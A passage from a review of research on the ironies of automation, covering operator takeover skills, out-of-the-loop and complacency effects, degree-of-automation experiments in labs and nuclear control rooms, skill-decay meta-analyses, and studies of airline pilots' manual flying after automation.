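| 8 | 0.6 | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | −4.0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | −4.9 | −16.9 |

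With a gain of 0.25, the temperature settles without overshooting. With 0.9, it is almost on target at the third reading but then drops well below, because the operator is still correcting an error that has already gone. With 1.1, each swing is larger than the last. The temperature would pass the 170 °C trip by the 19th reading, although the original disturbance was only 10 degrees and the operator was trying to remove it throughout.

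In general, the roots of λ² − λ + *g* = 0 give the factor by which the error changes from one reading to the next. Up to *g* = 0.25 the roots are real and the error shrinks without oscillating. Above 0.25 they are complex, so the error oscillates, and the swings change by a factor of √*g* at each reading. They die away if *g* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Overly cautious correction is also slow. At *g* = 0.05 the error doesn't oscillate, but it takes about 13 readings to halve, about as long as the swings take at *g* = 0.9.

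Timing matters just as much, because an operator who has kept the right gain but become slower can still lose control. With a gain of 0.9, an operator who saw each error immediately would get errors of 10, 1 and 0.1 degrees. If the operator reacts two readings late, the same gain sends the temperature nearly 18 degrees below the target and then 30 degrees above it, just past the vessel's safe operating limit.

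Bainbridge adds that a skilled operator can make much of a correction from memory because they know how the process will respond. An operator who is out of practice has to wait for the result of each action. If the temperature then swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last correction was too big, and the extra corrections add to their workload. The operator has probably taken over because something is wrong, so the usual actions may not work. For example, if deposits have halved the effect of the cooling valve, the operator has to move it twice as far as usual. Bainbridge concludes that a person taking over arguably needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

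### Knowledge of the process, and of its current state

To diagnose a fault, an operator needs to know how the process behaves. Bainbridge gives two reasons why this knowledge suffers under automation. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and she asks readers to think of a school subject they passed an exam in and have ignored since. People also develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute, because operators understand little of it and don't remember it when they need it.

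Written procedures don't make up for lost practice, since they can't cover every possibility. Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

The skills of an automated plant's first operators may hide the problem. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring much of the new automation, and Bainbridge reports a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Skill decay is the loss of an acquired skill through lack of use, but an operator who joined after automation may never have acquired the skill. Skill erosion covers both cases when the cause is automation doing the work that would have exercised the skill.

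Staff turnover can hide the loss of manual experience from a company that is watching for it. Suppose a plant has 20 operators when it automates, and each year the two longest-serving leave and are replaced by people who have never run it manually. After three years, 14 of the 20 still have manual experience, so a review of how well they handle takeovers may find nothing wrong. After ten years, none of them has it. Separately, each operator's own skills decay at a rate that depends on the skill.

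Operators seem to have noticed the risk. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night operators took over from the automation and ran the process by hand unless a manager was there. She thought part of the value of a skill is knowing that one could take over if necessary. She wrote that without that confidence, the job is "very boring but very responsible".

An operator who knows how a process generally behaves also needs to know its current state. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. They built up mostly predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. In the vessel example, they might know that the cooling valve has been opening wider all week, that a new batch of raw material goes in at four o'clock, and that one thermometer reads low.

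An operator called in by an alarm has none of this and must act on minimal information. Even in the slower of the earlier examples, the operator has only ten minutes between alarm and trip, less time than those manual operators took to get ready on a quiet night.

### Watching for something that almost never happens

Bainbridge thought monitoring was, if anything, a worse job to give a person. She cites laboratory studies, going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but someone must still notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep their attention on the instruments, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

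Automatic control also hides faults by compensating for them, as it did when deposits were slowly blocking the vessel's cooling pipes. An operator adjusting the valve by hand would have noticed the change every day.

A company usually installs automation because it does a job better than a person, and then asks a person to check its work. If a computer considers more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can't verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls even that an impossible job when the company chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task. She was writing about computers that follow programmed rules. The neural network described earlier has no such rules for the operator to check, even after the event.

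Later work on air traffic control supports her view of people's strengths and weaknesses. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists detecting rare, unexpected events among controllers' vulnerabilities. It also finds that controllers solve problems very effectively when accurate information stays in front of them, and that they can do better than automation when a solution needs creativity. As an example of an unforeseeable failure, it describes a construction worker cutting the power supply to New York's approach control centre with a digger. The person on duty can be the best available resource for handling such an event but still be poorly placed to notice it coming.

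Some of the evidence Bainbridge reviewed did not support her argument. In one study, pilots reported planning less deeply when an autopilot was flying in abnormal weather, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with the conditions. But they reported planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, because the autopilot freed them to think. In another study, people controlled a single quantity better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Automating routine work can therefore improve a person's response to an unexpected event while the automation keeps working. Bainbridge was mainly concerned with what happens once it stops, and she supported that concern with a well-reasoned argument but few measurements.

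### Three different reasons for a bad takeover

Bainbridge's mechanisms produce three problems that are hard to tell apart by their results. Suppose the vessel's automatic controller fails on three nights, and each time the operator on duty lets the temperature reach the trip point.

Karim immediately understands what has happened, but he opens the cooling valve too far, then closes it too far, and the temperature swings out of control. His skill has eroded, so he no longer has a feel for how far to move the valve in response to a change in temperature.

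Ingrid practises on a simulator every month and controls the temperature well there. Tonight she was busy with another part of the plant, so she doesn't know that the cooling pipes are partly blocked, and she spends most of her ten minutes finding out. This is an out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person takes over badly because they haven't been following the state of the system.

Tom was also well practised, and he was sitting in front of the right screen. A fouled thermometer had been reading 150 °C all night. He could have compared it with a second thermometer in two minutes, but the two had agreed for years and he had stopped looking. This reduced checking of automation that has long worked well is called automation complacency.

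More practice with the valve would help Karim, who would use the wrong gain even after a good briefing on the state of the plant. The briefing would help Ingrid, but practice would do little for her. Neither would make Tom look at the second thermometer. A company that reads only the record of trips can't tell which remedy it needs. It could learn more by testing unaided performance, which is how well someone does the task without the automation. If operators who start with a full briefing and no automation still let the temperature swing, lack of information is not the cause.

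The three problems can make one another worse. An operator who seldom checks the automation is likely to lose track of the plant's current state, and one who has lost confidence in their own skill may be slower to doubt the automation. A report for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, still lists loss of situation awareness, complacency and degraded manual skills as separate problems of highly automated systems. Situation awareness means knowing what a system is doing and what it is likely to do next. Some researchers also include lost skills in the "out-of-the-loop problem", so a finding about it may concern any of the three.

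Complacency is often a reasonable response to experience. Suppose a controller develops a fault once in 10,000 hours, and an operator who works 1,800 hours a year spends two minutes of each hour checking it. The operator will find a fault about once every five and a half years, after some 330 hours of checks that otherwise find nothing. As the controller becomes more reliable, the operator's own experience gives less reason to keep checking it, even though the one fault may be very serious.

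A closely related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations, or to do nothing because it has given no warning. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, applies this and Bainbridge's other points to AI assistants. People already tend to favor an AI system's output without questioning it. Seeing a recommendation before or after forming their own view can also change their decision in complex ways that they are unlikely to notice. For instance, if an assistant writes a first diagnosis of every plant upset, the operator may spend the available time looking for evidence that fits it. The article also warns that people who hand over parts of their work may develop only a shallow understanding of the subject, but it draws this concern from aviation and doesn't measure any such loss in AI users.

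### Experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in an experiment, reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and varied how much control each person kept. Then the expert system failed and people had to decide alone. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness of the situation, and those who had been less aware took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it. Because people had used the automation only briefly, the experiment provides evidence about attention and understanding but little about skill decay.

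Researchers later described such differences in terms of the degree of automation, or how much of a task is automated. A common scheme divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation may do more or less of the work in each stage. On the National Research Council's ten-step scale for decisions, the computer offers no help at the bottom, suggests one option in the middle, and decides everything at the top, ignoring the person.

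In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined the available experiments. They expected a higher degree of automation to improve performance while the automation worked and worsen it when the automation failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes the criteria for including an experiment in the meta-analysis. Each experiment had to vary the degree of automation, measure performance on the automated task, and measure either situation awareness or performance after an unexpected failure. Eighteen studies met these criteria.

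Many of these studies didn't report effect sizes, so the researchers worked with ranks. Within each study they ranked the degrees of automation from low to high and ranked the results in each condition, treating two results as tied if the difference wasn't statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau (τ), which is +1 if a measure goes up with every increase in automation, −1 if it always goes down, and 0 if it has no consistent direction.

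| Measure | Studies | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages are all in the expected direction, but the results varied a good deal. Endsley and Kiris's experiment was among the clearest, with a τ of −0.84 for both takeover and awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, people controlled a changing simulated task under several degrees of automation. More automation went with better awareness (τ = +0.60) and made almost no difference to performance after a failure (τ = +0.03).

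The evidence on takeover is weaker than it appears in the summary. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and got p = 0.031 for takeover and 0.049 for awareness. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.06 and 0.10. Ranks also don't measure the size of a difference, so a takeover that is a tenth of a second slower counts the same as one that is a minute slower, provided both differences are significant. A plant manager therefore can't work out from an average τ of −0.34 how many seconds of delay or failed takeovers to expect.

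The most striking result comes from comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses the action. Six studies made this comparison, but only two measured takeover, and the average τ for takeover in those two was −0.90. The researchers suggest that people stay aware of a situation by choosing what to do about it, much as they remember words better when they produce them than when they only read them. This explanation is plausible and fits Bainbridge's argument.

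### Do professionals show the same effect?

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that these results apply to real control rooms. Their paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* points out that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students, who had typically had a few hours' training. In one of the four, military personnel did a task outside their own expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign of the predicted trade-off across the four studies, but only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured takeover after a failure. Its τ was 0, which under the ranking method means that the researchers didn't detect a difference, and a small study can easily miss a difference that exists.

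Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four of their own control-room studies from 1998 to 2009 in a set of slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In the latest study, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to 50 percent power while operators helped it through failures. The researchers searched the performance data, video and interviews for moments when crews were out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which crews were in the loop, and had experts examine the cases. They concluded that the expected drop in performance was absent.

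In an experiment on a simulator owned by the French power company EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient (p < 0.014) but had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. This is a weak test of professional skill because the slides reporting it describe most participants as engineers, working alone and free to ignore the automated procedures, although a later summary table lists the participants as licensed operators.

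The strongest test, reported by Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, used a nuclear simulator that reproduced a full control room. Eight licensed crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, following the procedures manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During the tests, a valve failed to close. More automation didn't significantly affect how crews handled this failure or how heavy they found the workload, and their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

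Wickens and colleagues replied in the same journal that the experiment hadn't properly tested their model. It didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself disappears or gives bad advice, but in the experiment the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. A system that helps crews deal with faults might well help more if it does more, as long as it works.

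They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various plant quantities were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Eight crews may also have been too few to detect a difference. With eight crews compared across two conditions, the average difference must be about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences for an 80 percent chance of reaching significance. A difference of half a standard deviation would reach significance less than one time in four.

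The operators' own ratings conflict with the awareness result. As the degree of automation increased, the crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty and poorer cooperation with the automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance hadn't changed. However, in their 2018 slides, the degree of automation accounted for 41 percent of the relevant variation in the ratings of cooperation and 20 percent in those of out-of-the-loop difficulty. The slides' figure for situation awareness is 30 percent, but it comes from a test for a straight-line trend. The overall test used for the ratings gives about 11 percent for awareness, with p = 0.05. The awareness result, which most directly contradicts the lumberjack effect, is therefore statistically weaker than the ratings that support the effect. But operators can feel out of the loop and still perform well.

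The objection about the valve led to a disagreement over what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined the term either too narrowly or too broadly, and use three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition. In Tom's case, the controller follows its program exactly but lets the vessel overheat because the thermometer is fouled. An operator has to deal with that just as they would with a controller that has lost power. Studies of automation failure should therefore include faults elsewhere that lead automation to do the wrong thing. Even by that definition, the valve experiment didn't test automation failure, because the stuck valve didn't make the procedure system give the crews bad advice.

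*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) described plans for simulator experiments closer to the disputed case. They would cover failures in which automatic systems work against one another or keep operating beyond their limitations. Operators would work individually, so the results would not include the help that crew members give each other.

More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that degree of automation may be hard to define in a real plant. When they tried to classify six realistic scenarios from their 1998 study using records of what each automatic device did, they could produce almost any order by changing the formula. They also cite a US aviation working group, which found that several airlines had given up rigid levels of automation because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't form a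 single scale. Other factors may also matter more than the degree of automation. A study at Sweden's Ringhals nuclear plant, *Automation Inflicted Differences on Operator Performance in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, found that time pressure and the criticality of the situation affected operators' performance and mental workload more than differences in automation did.

Laboratory experiments therefore give fair evidence that people can perform worse when they take over after automation has been making their decisions, but they don't establish how much worse. It is still unclear whether the same happens to professional crews. The control-room studies are a good reason not to assume so, but they are too small and too different from the disputed case to rule it out.

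### What an afternoon's experiment cannot show

Neither side of this dispute tested skill erosion. An experiment typically lasts a few hours, while an operator who works 1,800 hours a year for five years spends 9,000 hours with the automation. Students who learned a task the same day have no long-held skill to lose. If they take over badly, it is probably because they weren't following the task, trusted the automation too much or never learned to do the task well by hand. The results can support Bainbridge's points about monitoring and the current state of a process, but they don't show how far years of disuse weaken an operator's gain, timing or knowledge.

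Short experiments probably also understate complacency. The automation has to fail during the session for there to be anything to measure, so participants have at most a few hours of reliable operation in which to come to trust it, while a plant operator may go years without seeing a failure. If the automation fails several times in a session, participants learn to expect failures. Professional crews in a simulator are also likely to suspect a planned fault and to watch more closely than they would on a real night shift.

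There is even less evidence about people who use AI systems outside control rooms. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that generative AI automates all four stages of a task at once, and that nobody knows whether the lumberjack effect persists, grows or changes under these conditions. It says that the classical effects have been found only in trained operators doing bounded tasks. "Trained" overstates the experience of many participants, who were students with a few hours' practice, so evidence is also lacking for long-term professional users of automation.

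To measure the effect of disuse, researchers would have to compare people who have gone different lengths of time without doing a task, or follow the same people for years, and test their unaided performance. They would also have to brief everyone fully on the state of the system beforehand, so that missing information couldn't explain a slow response. A licensed crew's performance in a two-hour experiment, even if perfect, reflects the manual practice its members have had over their careers, so it can't be used to predict how successors with less practice will perform.

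## Which skills fade without practice, and how fast?

Psychologists have studied skill decay for more than a century, usually by teaching people a task, keeping them away from it for a time and then testing them again. These experiments usually don't involve automation, but they isolate the effect of disuse, which an afternoon's experiment on taking over from automation can't do.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles, then excluded 11 extreme ones, leaving 178. It expressed each loss as an effect size, *d*, which is the average score after a period without practice minus the average at the end of training, divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. Suppose a group of operators averages 80 points on a simulator test at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 10, and averages 70 a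 year later. Then *d* is −1, and the average operator now scores lower than 84 percent of the group did at the end of training.

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) applied the same method to studies from the same period, but only to procedural skills, which are learned actions that involve physical movement, such as resuscitating a patient, flying an aircraft or tracking a moving target. It left out the purely mental tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables. The table gives the average *d* in each analysis, with the number of results in brackets.

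| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues: all skills | Tatel's rerun: accuracy of procedural skills |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 0.02 (3) | counted in the next row |
| 1–7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
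| Over 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Both analyses found large losses after six months or more. The newer one mainly revises the estimate for the first week, when procedural skills hardly fade at all. The large early loss that Arthur and colleagues found probably came from the mental tasks in their collection.

Their evidence that loss grows with time is also weaker than it looks. The average loss is larger within a week than after one to three months, presumably because different studies used different tasks. They report a correlation of −0.51 between the length of disuse and *d*, but they calculated it from only eight averages, and a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in five.

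For more than a year without practice, Arthur and colleagues' abstract gives a *d* of −1.4, although their detailed results give −1.27, from three data points. A *d* of −1.4 means that the average person scored below about 92 percent of the scores at the end of training. On the simulator test, that would be a fall from 80 points to 66. Arthur and colleagues incorrectly interpret the figure to mean that the average person performed at less than 92 percent of their earlier level.

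### Half the gain in six to thirteen months

Tatel and Phillip Ackerman had far more data, 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, for *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version of the dissertation. They estimated how much the loss grows with each month of disuse, instead of sorting the studies into bands. The loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month on tests of accuracy, and by 0.06 on tests of speed or of speed and accuracy together. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for the mixed measures.

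Arthur and colleagues had also found that speed declined less than accuracy (−0.32 against −1.00). But people who feel rusty can slow down to avoid mistakes, so, as Tatel points out, a change in either measure may reflect that choice instead of a change in skill. Control room operators may not be able to slow down. With only two minutes between an alarm and a trip, an operator who takes extra care may act too late.

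Results also vary widely around these averages. In Tatel's analysis, the length of disuse explained only about 14 percent of the real variation in accuracy results and 5 percent in speed results. Only 14 of the 493 periods of disuse were longer than a year, and nearly half were shorter than a week. A half-life of 6.5 months is therefore a reasonable first guess for a skill that nobody has tested, but a poor basis for one plant's training schedule.

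Skill seems to fade more slowly on practical tasks than on laboratory ones. Arthur and colleagues found almost no difference (−0.93 against −0.98), but Tatel found that accuracy declined by about 0.05 standard deviations a month on real-world tasks and 0.16 on laboratory tasks. The predicted loss after a year is roughly 0.9 standard deviations for real-world tasks and 2 for laboratory tasks. Motivation may explain some of this difference, or perhaps people with real jobs were never completely away from the task. Tatel suspects that many researchers didn't report occasional practice. Accuracy faded more slowly in the studies that did report it.

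Tatel's tasks range from tennis to tank gunnery and include no control-room work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises a 2020 review by Vlasblom and colleagues of skill retention in safety-critical professions, which found that retention depends on initial training, practice or refreshers, and the complexity of the task. In Tatel's results, practice and complexity also matter, and skill at more complex tasks tends to fade more slowly, possibly because people put more effort into learning them. But the real-world tasks were also the more complex ones, so it isn't clear whether the skill is protected by the task's complexity or by its being a real-world task.

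### Do mental skills fade faster than physical ones?

A takeover needs both cognitive and physical skill. Working out why the vessel is heating up is mostly cognitive, while moving the cooling valve by the right amount at the right time is partly physical. Arthur and colleagues found that skill declined more on cognitive tasks (an average change of −1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75). *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, also found more decay in tasks with greater cognitive demands.

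Some of the gap between cognitive and physical tasks comes from how researchers measured them. In Arthur and colleagues' data, 87 percent of the results for cognitive tasks measured accuracy, compared with 72 percent for physical tasks, and accuracy measures show about three times as much loss as speed measures. That imbalance would produce a gap of about 0.10, a quarter of the 0.40 they found. Memorising nonsense syllables is also a poor stand-in for diagnosing a fault, where an operator can reason from how the plant works. The difference is probably real, but its size in a control room is unknown. Tatel and Ackerman's larger review can't settle this because they left out tasks without a physical component.

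### What changes the rate

Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. If a trainee needs ten attempts to complete a shutdown without an error and then does five more, that is 50 percent overlearning. According to Tatel, a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found that overlearning moderately improved retention (*d* = 0.63). Arthur and colleagues couldn't test this properly because 148 of their 178 results included no information about overlearning. They also question the concept, because people keep getting faster and more fluent long after their first perfect attempt, so the extra practice may simply be more learning.

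Two people who pass the same test may lose the skill at different rates. Arthur and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Bahrick in which people with earlier training retained more, even though everyone had performed equally well when the new training ended. This suggests that if an operator who ran a plant manually for ten years and a recruit who has just passed the simulator course get the same score today, the recruit's skill will fade faster.

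Researchers disagree about whether people forget fixed procedures, such as a pre-flight check, faster than continuous control, such as holding a temperature by hand. Early reviews and *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* report that people forget fixed procedures faster. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite (−0.71 for fixed procedures, −1.04 for continuous tasks), but most of their continuous tasks were cognitive and most of their fixed ones were not, which may explain the result. Tatel found no difference in accuracy, but people retained continuous tasks better on measures that combined speed and accuracy. Most of the results on those combined measures came from medicine and dentistry.

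Continuous control has a clear advantage because it gives feedback. An operator who overshoots the target temperature sees the mistake and can make a smaller correction next time, but one who skips a step in a shutdown may not notice until it causes a problem. Long procedures are also harder to complete correctly when every step is necessary. If an operator has a 95 percent chance of remembering each step, independently of the others, the chance of remembering all of them is 77 percent for five steps and 36 percent for twenty. A written checklist removes much of this risk if the operator picks the right one and has time to read it.

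The similarity between training and test made the largest difference of any factor in Arthur and colleagues' analysis. The average loss was −0.94 when people took the same test in the same place, and −2.07 when something had changed. Only four results fall in the second group, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but a gap is plausible because familiar surroundings contain cues that help people remember. The other 174 results come from unchanged conditions. A real emergency differs from training in many ways, so published rates of decay may understate how badly people would do in one.

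People also relearn quickly. In a 1906 study that Tatel describes, the psychologist Edgar Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained over 11 days. He and other early researchers lost some skill during their breaks, but they recovered it in less time than they had taken to learn it.

An average score can hide skill loss because people relearn quickly during the test. Suppose an operator returns to the simulator after a year and scores 50, 80 and 90 on three attempts. The average is 73, but in an emergency the operator would have performed at the level of the first attempt. Tatel used the first attempt wherever researchers reported it, but often they didn't. In 122 of the results from gaps longer than a week, people appeared to have improved while they were away. Relearning during the test is one likely reason, which suggests that the other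 losses are underestimated too. Fast relearning is useful when a company knows a week ahead that it will have to run the plant manually, but it helps little with ten minutes' notice.

### A simple model of decay and practice

Gan and Gan use a simple rule for how ability changes over time. Some of the existing skill survives each period, and practice adds to it:

skill next period = *q* × skill now + what practice adds

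Here *q* is the fraction of the skill that survives each period without practice. If *q* is 0.9, then 0.9ⁿ of the skill is left after *n* periods, and half is lost after ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 periods. A period can be a week, a month or a year, so a value of *q* is meaningful only if the length of the period is given.

The model also covers operators who practise less without stopping. Suppose *q* is 0.9 a month and manual work adds 8 points of skill a month. Skill settles at 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80 points, where practice replaces what fades. If automation takes over most of the manual work and the remainder adds only 2 points a month, skill drifts down towards 20, reaching about 52 after six months and 37 after a year. Skill never drops suddenly enough in one month to alert a manager.

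Gan and Gan chose a 10 percent loss per period as an illustration. A company would have to measure *q*, the fraction of skill kept each period, for each task, and the result depends on which score counts as no skill. Suppose an operator's test score falls from 80 to 58 over three months without practice. If zero counts as no skill, *q* is (58/80)^(1/3), or about 0.90 a month, and the half-life is about 6.5 months. But if an untrained person would score 40 on the same test, the operator has gone from 40 points above that baseline to 18. Then *q* is about 0.77 a month, and the half-life is about 2.6 months.

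A constant *q* means assuming that people lose a fixed fraction of their remaining skill each month, so the loss slows as the skill shrinks. Tatel's estimates instead follow a straight line, in which people lose the same amount every month. The table compares the share of the training gain that remains under each pattern.

| Months without practice | Constant *q* of 0.9 a month | Tatel's straight line for accuracy |
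|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 68% |
| 6 | 53% | 52% |
| 9 | 39% | 36% |
| 12 | 28% | 20% |
| 15 | 21% | 5% |

For the first nine months, the two are so close that few experiments could distinguish them. They separate after a year, but there is little data for periods that long. Tatel found that curved lines fitted the accuracy results better, but rejected them because they implied that skill recovers at some point during disuse. The choice can matter a good deal in practice. *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, an Australian defence report, found that the predictions of training models depend heavily on how modellers represent the gain and loss of skill.

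The model also doesn't account for a person's past skill. It gives the same predictions for a veteran whose skill has fallen to 40 points and a beginner who has just reached 40, although the veteran will probably regain skill much faster than the beginner gains it.

### Can operators keep a skill by watching?

The people in these studies mostly stopped doing the task. An operator in an automated plant still reads the displays and sees how the process responds, which could preserve some of the skill, especially the knowledge needed for diagnosis. Arthur and colleagues counted mental rehearsal as practice, so they excluded studies that involved it. A 1994 meta-analysis they cite found that mental practice helped people retain both physical and cognitive skills, but helped more with cognitive ones. If an operator regularly predicts where the cooling valve will move next and then checks, the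 cognitive part of the skill may last longer than the physical part, the reverse of the order in the 1998 results.

How much practice operators get from watching an automated system depends on how they watch. The operators Bainbridge described, who wrote down readings without noticing what they were, would have rehearsed very little. Even attentive watching gives operators no feedback on their own gain (how strongly they respond to an error) or timing, because the controller makes every correction.

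Working beside automation could also harm skills in a way that time away from the job would not. Tatel describes two main explanations of forgetting, that memories weaken with time and that skills learned later interfere with earlier ones. An operator who has spent five years acknowledging alarms and letting the controller respond has practised a different reaction to the same signal. If interference matters here, that operator might take over less well than a colleague who spent the five years away from the plant. Retention studies can't show whether this happens, because their participants weren't learning to supervise a machine in the meantime.

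## Have working professionals lost skill after automation?

Airline pilots are a good group to test because they work with automation for years and still need a licence to fly without it. People in the retention studies stopped doing a task altogether, whereas pilots of automated aircraft work every week but leave most of the flying to the autopilot. If they fly badly without it, they may have lost skill, but they may also have tried less hard, faced a harder task than the comparison group, or always been weaker pilots.

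### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline in a simulator. Each pilot flew an approach in cloud and a crosswind with one engine shut down. They had no autopilot, automatic throttle or flight director (a display that shows the pilot where to steer). They had to follow a radio beam towards the runway using only the basic instruments, which pilots call flying on raw data. The runway was still hidden at the lowest permitted height, so they had to climb away.

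An examiner judged that 78 percent of the pilots flew to the standard the airline wanted and the other 22 percent were tolerable but noticeably weaker. A second examiner scored 16 of the flights independently and almost always agreed. All 66 pilots had just passed their annual licence check, so the experiment compared good pilots with adequate ones.

In the simulator's recordings, the weaker pilots wandered from side to side on the beam about 2.4 times as much as the better pilots. Their slow movements of the control wheel, which banks the aircraft, had 2.5 times the power. Power rises with the square of a movement's size, so these movements were about 1.6 times as large. This resembles the fault in gain that Bainbridge described.

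In the month before the test, the pilots had made between zero and ten approaches by hand, with an average of three. Ebbatson found that performance depended significantly on this recent manual flying, but not on how much they had done over their careers. For example, recent practice affected how well they held their airspeed. However, pilots often decide for themselves when to disconnect the autopilot, so those who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often. That would produce the same result without anyone losing skill.

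When asked how flying a highly automated aircraft had affected their manual ability, 77 percent of the pilots said it had deteriorated and 7 percent said it had improved. Many of those who reported an improvement were young pilots still gaining experience.

Ebbatson's pilots were also volunteers, and weaker pilots may avoid volunteering for a test. To deal with this, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues chose pilots at random for *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014) and had their airline schedule the test as part of their duties. Volunteers replaced two captains who reported sick. The researchers chose two groups that differed as much as possible in recent practice.

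| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Broke a licensing limit in the test | 7 | 2 |

Late in a simulated night flight, the autopilot failed and each pilot had to follow the beam and land using raw data. The captains had more than four times the experience of the other pilots, but their typical deviation from the beam was more than twice as large. A quarter of the captains strayed far enough to have failed a licence test. The difference in average accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in failures is less certain, because a gap that large between groups of this size would occur by chance about one time in 14.

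The groups differed in age, rank and time since training, as well as in how much practice they had. The captains also flew a simulated Airbus A340, while the first officers flew a simulated A320, which weighs less than a quarter as much. Airbus gives the two types similar cockpits and controls, but some of the difference in performance may still come from the aircraft.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann partly separated these explanations. They tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a raw-data approach, comparing captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and long-haul pilots flew less accurately. If age or time since flight school were the main cause, captains on both fleets should have done worse than first officers. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than time since flight school, total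 flying hours or hours on the aircraft type. *Stirring the Pot*, which grouped airline pilots in the same way, also links fine control to recent practice, especially on long-haul fleets.

This is good evidence that lack of practice weakens manual control, but it is less clear how much automation contributes. Long-haul pilots lose practice partly because the autopilot does most of the flying and partly because they make only a few flights a month. A pilot who landed an old, unautomated airliner three times a month might lose skill too. A 1995 study by Veillette, which Haslbeck and colleagues describe, addresses automation more directly. It found that pilots used to automated cockpits strayed further from the ideal path in manual flight than pilots used to conventional ones.

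### Hand control and the thinking behind it

Besides following a beam, a pilot flying without automation has to know where the aircraft is, remember what comes next and notice when an instrument is wrong. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested both manual and mental skills in 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. A copilot working for the researchers carried out the pilots' instructions but never pointed out a mistake.

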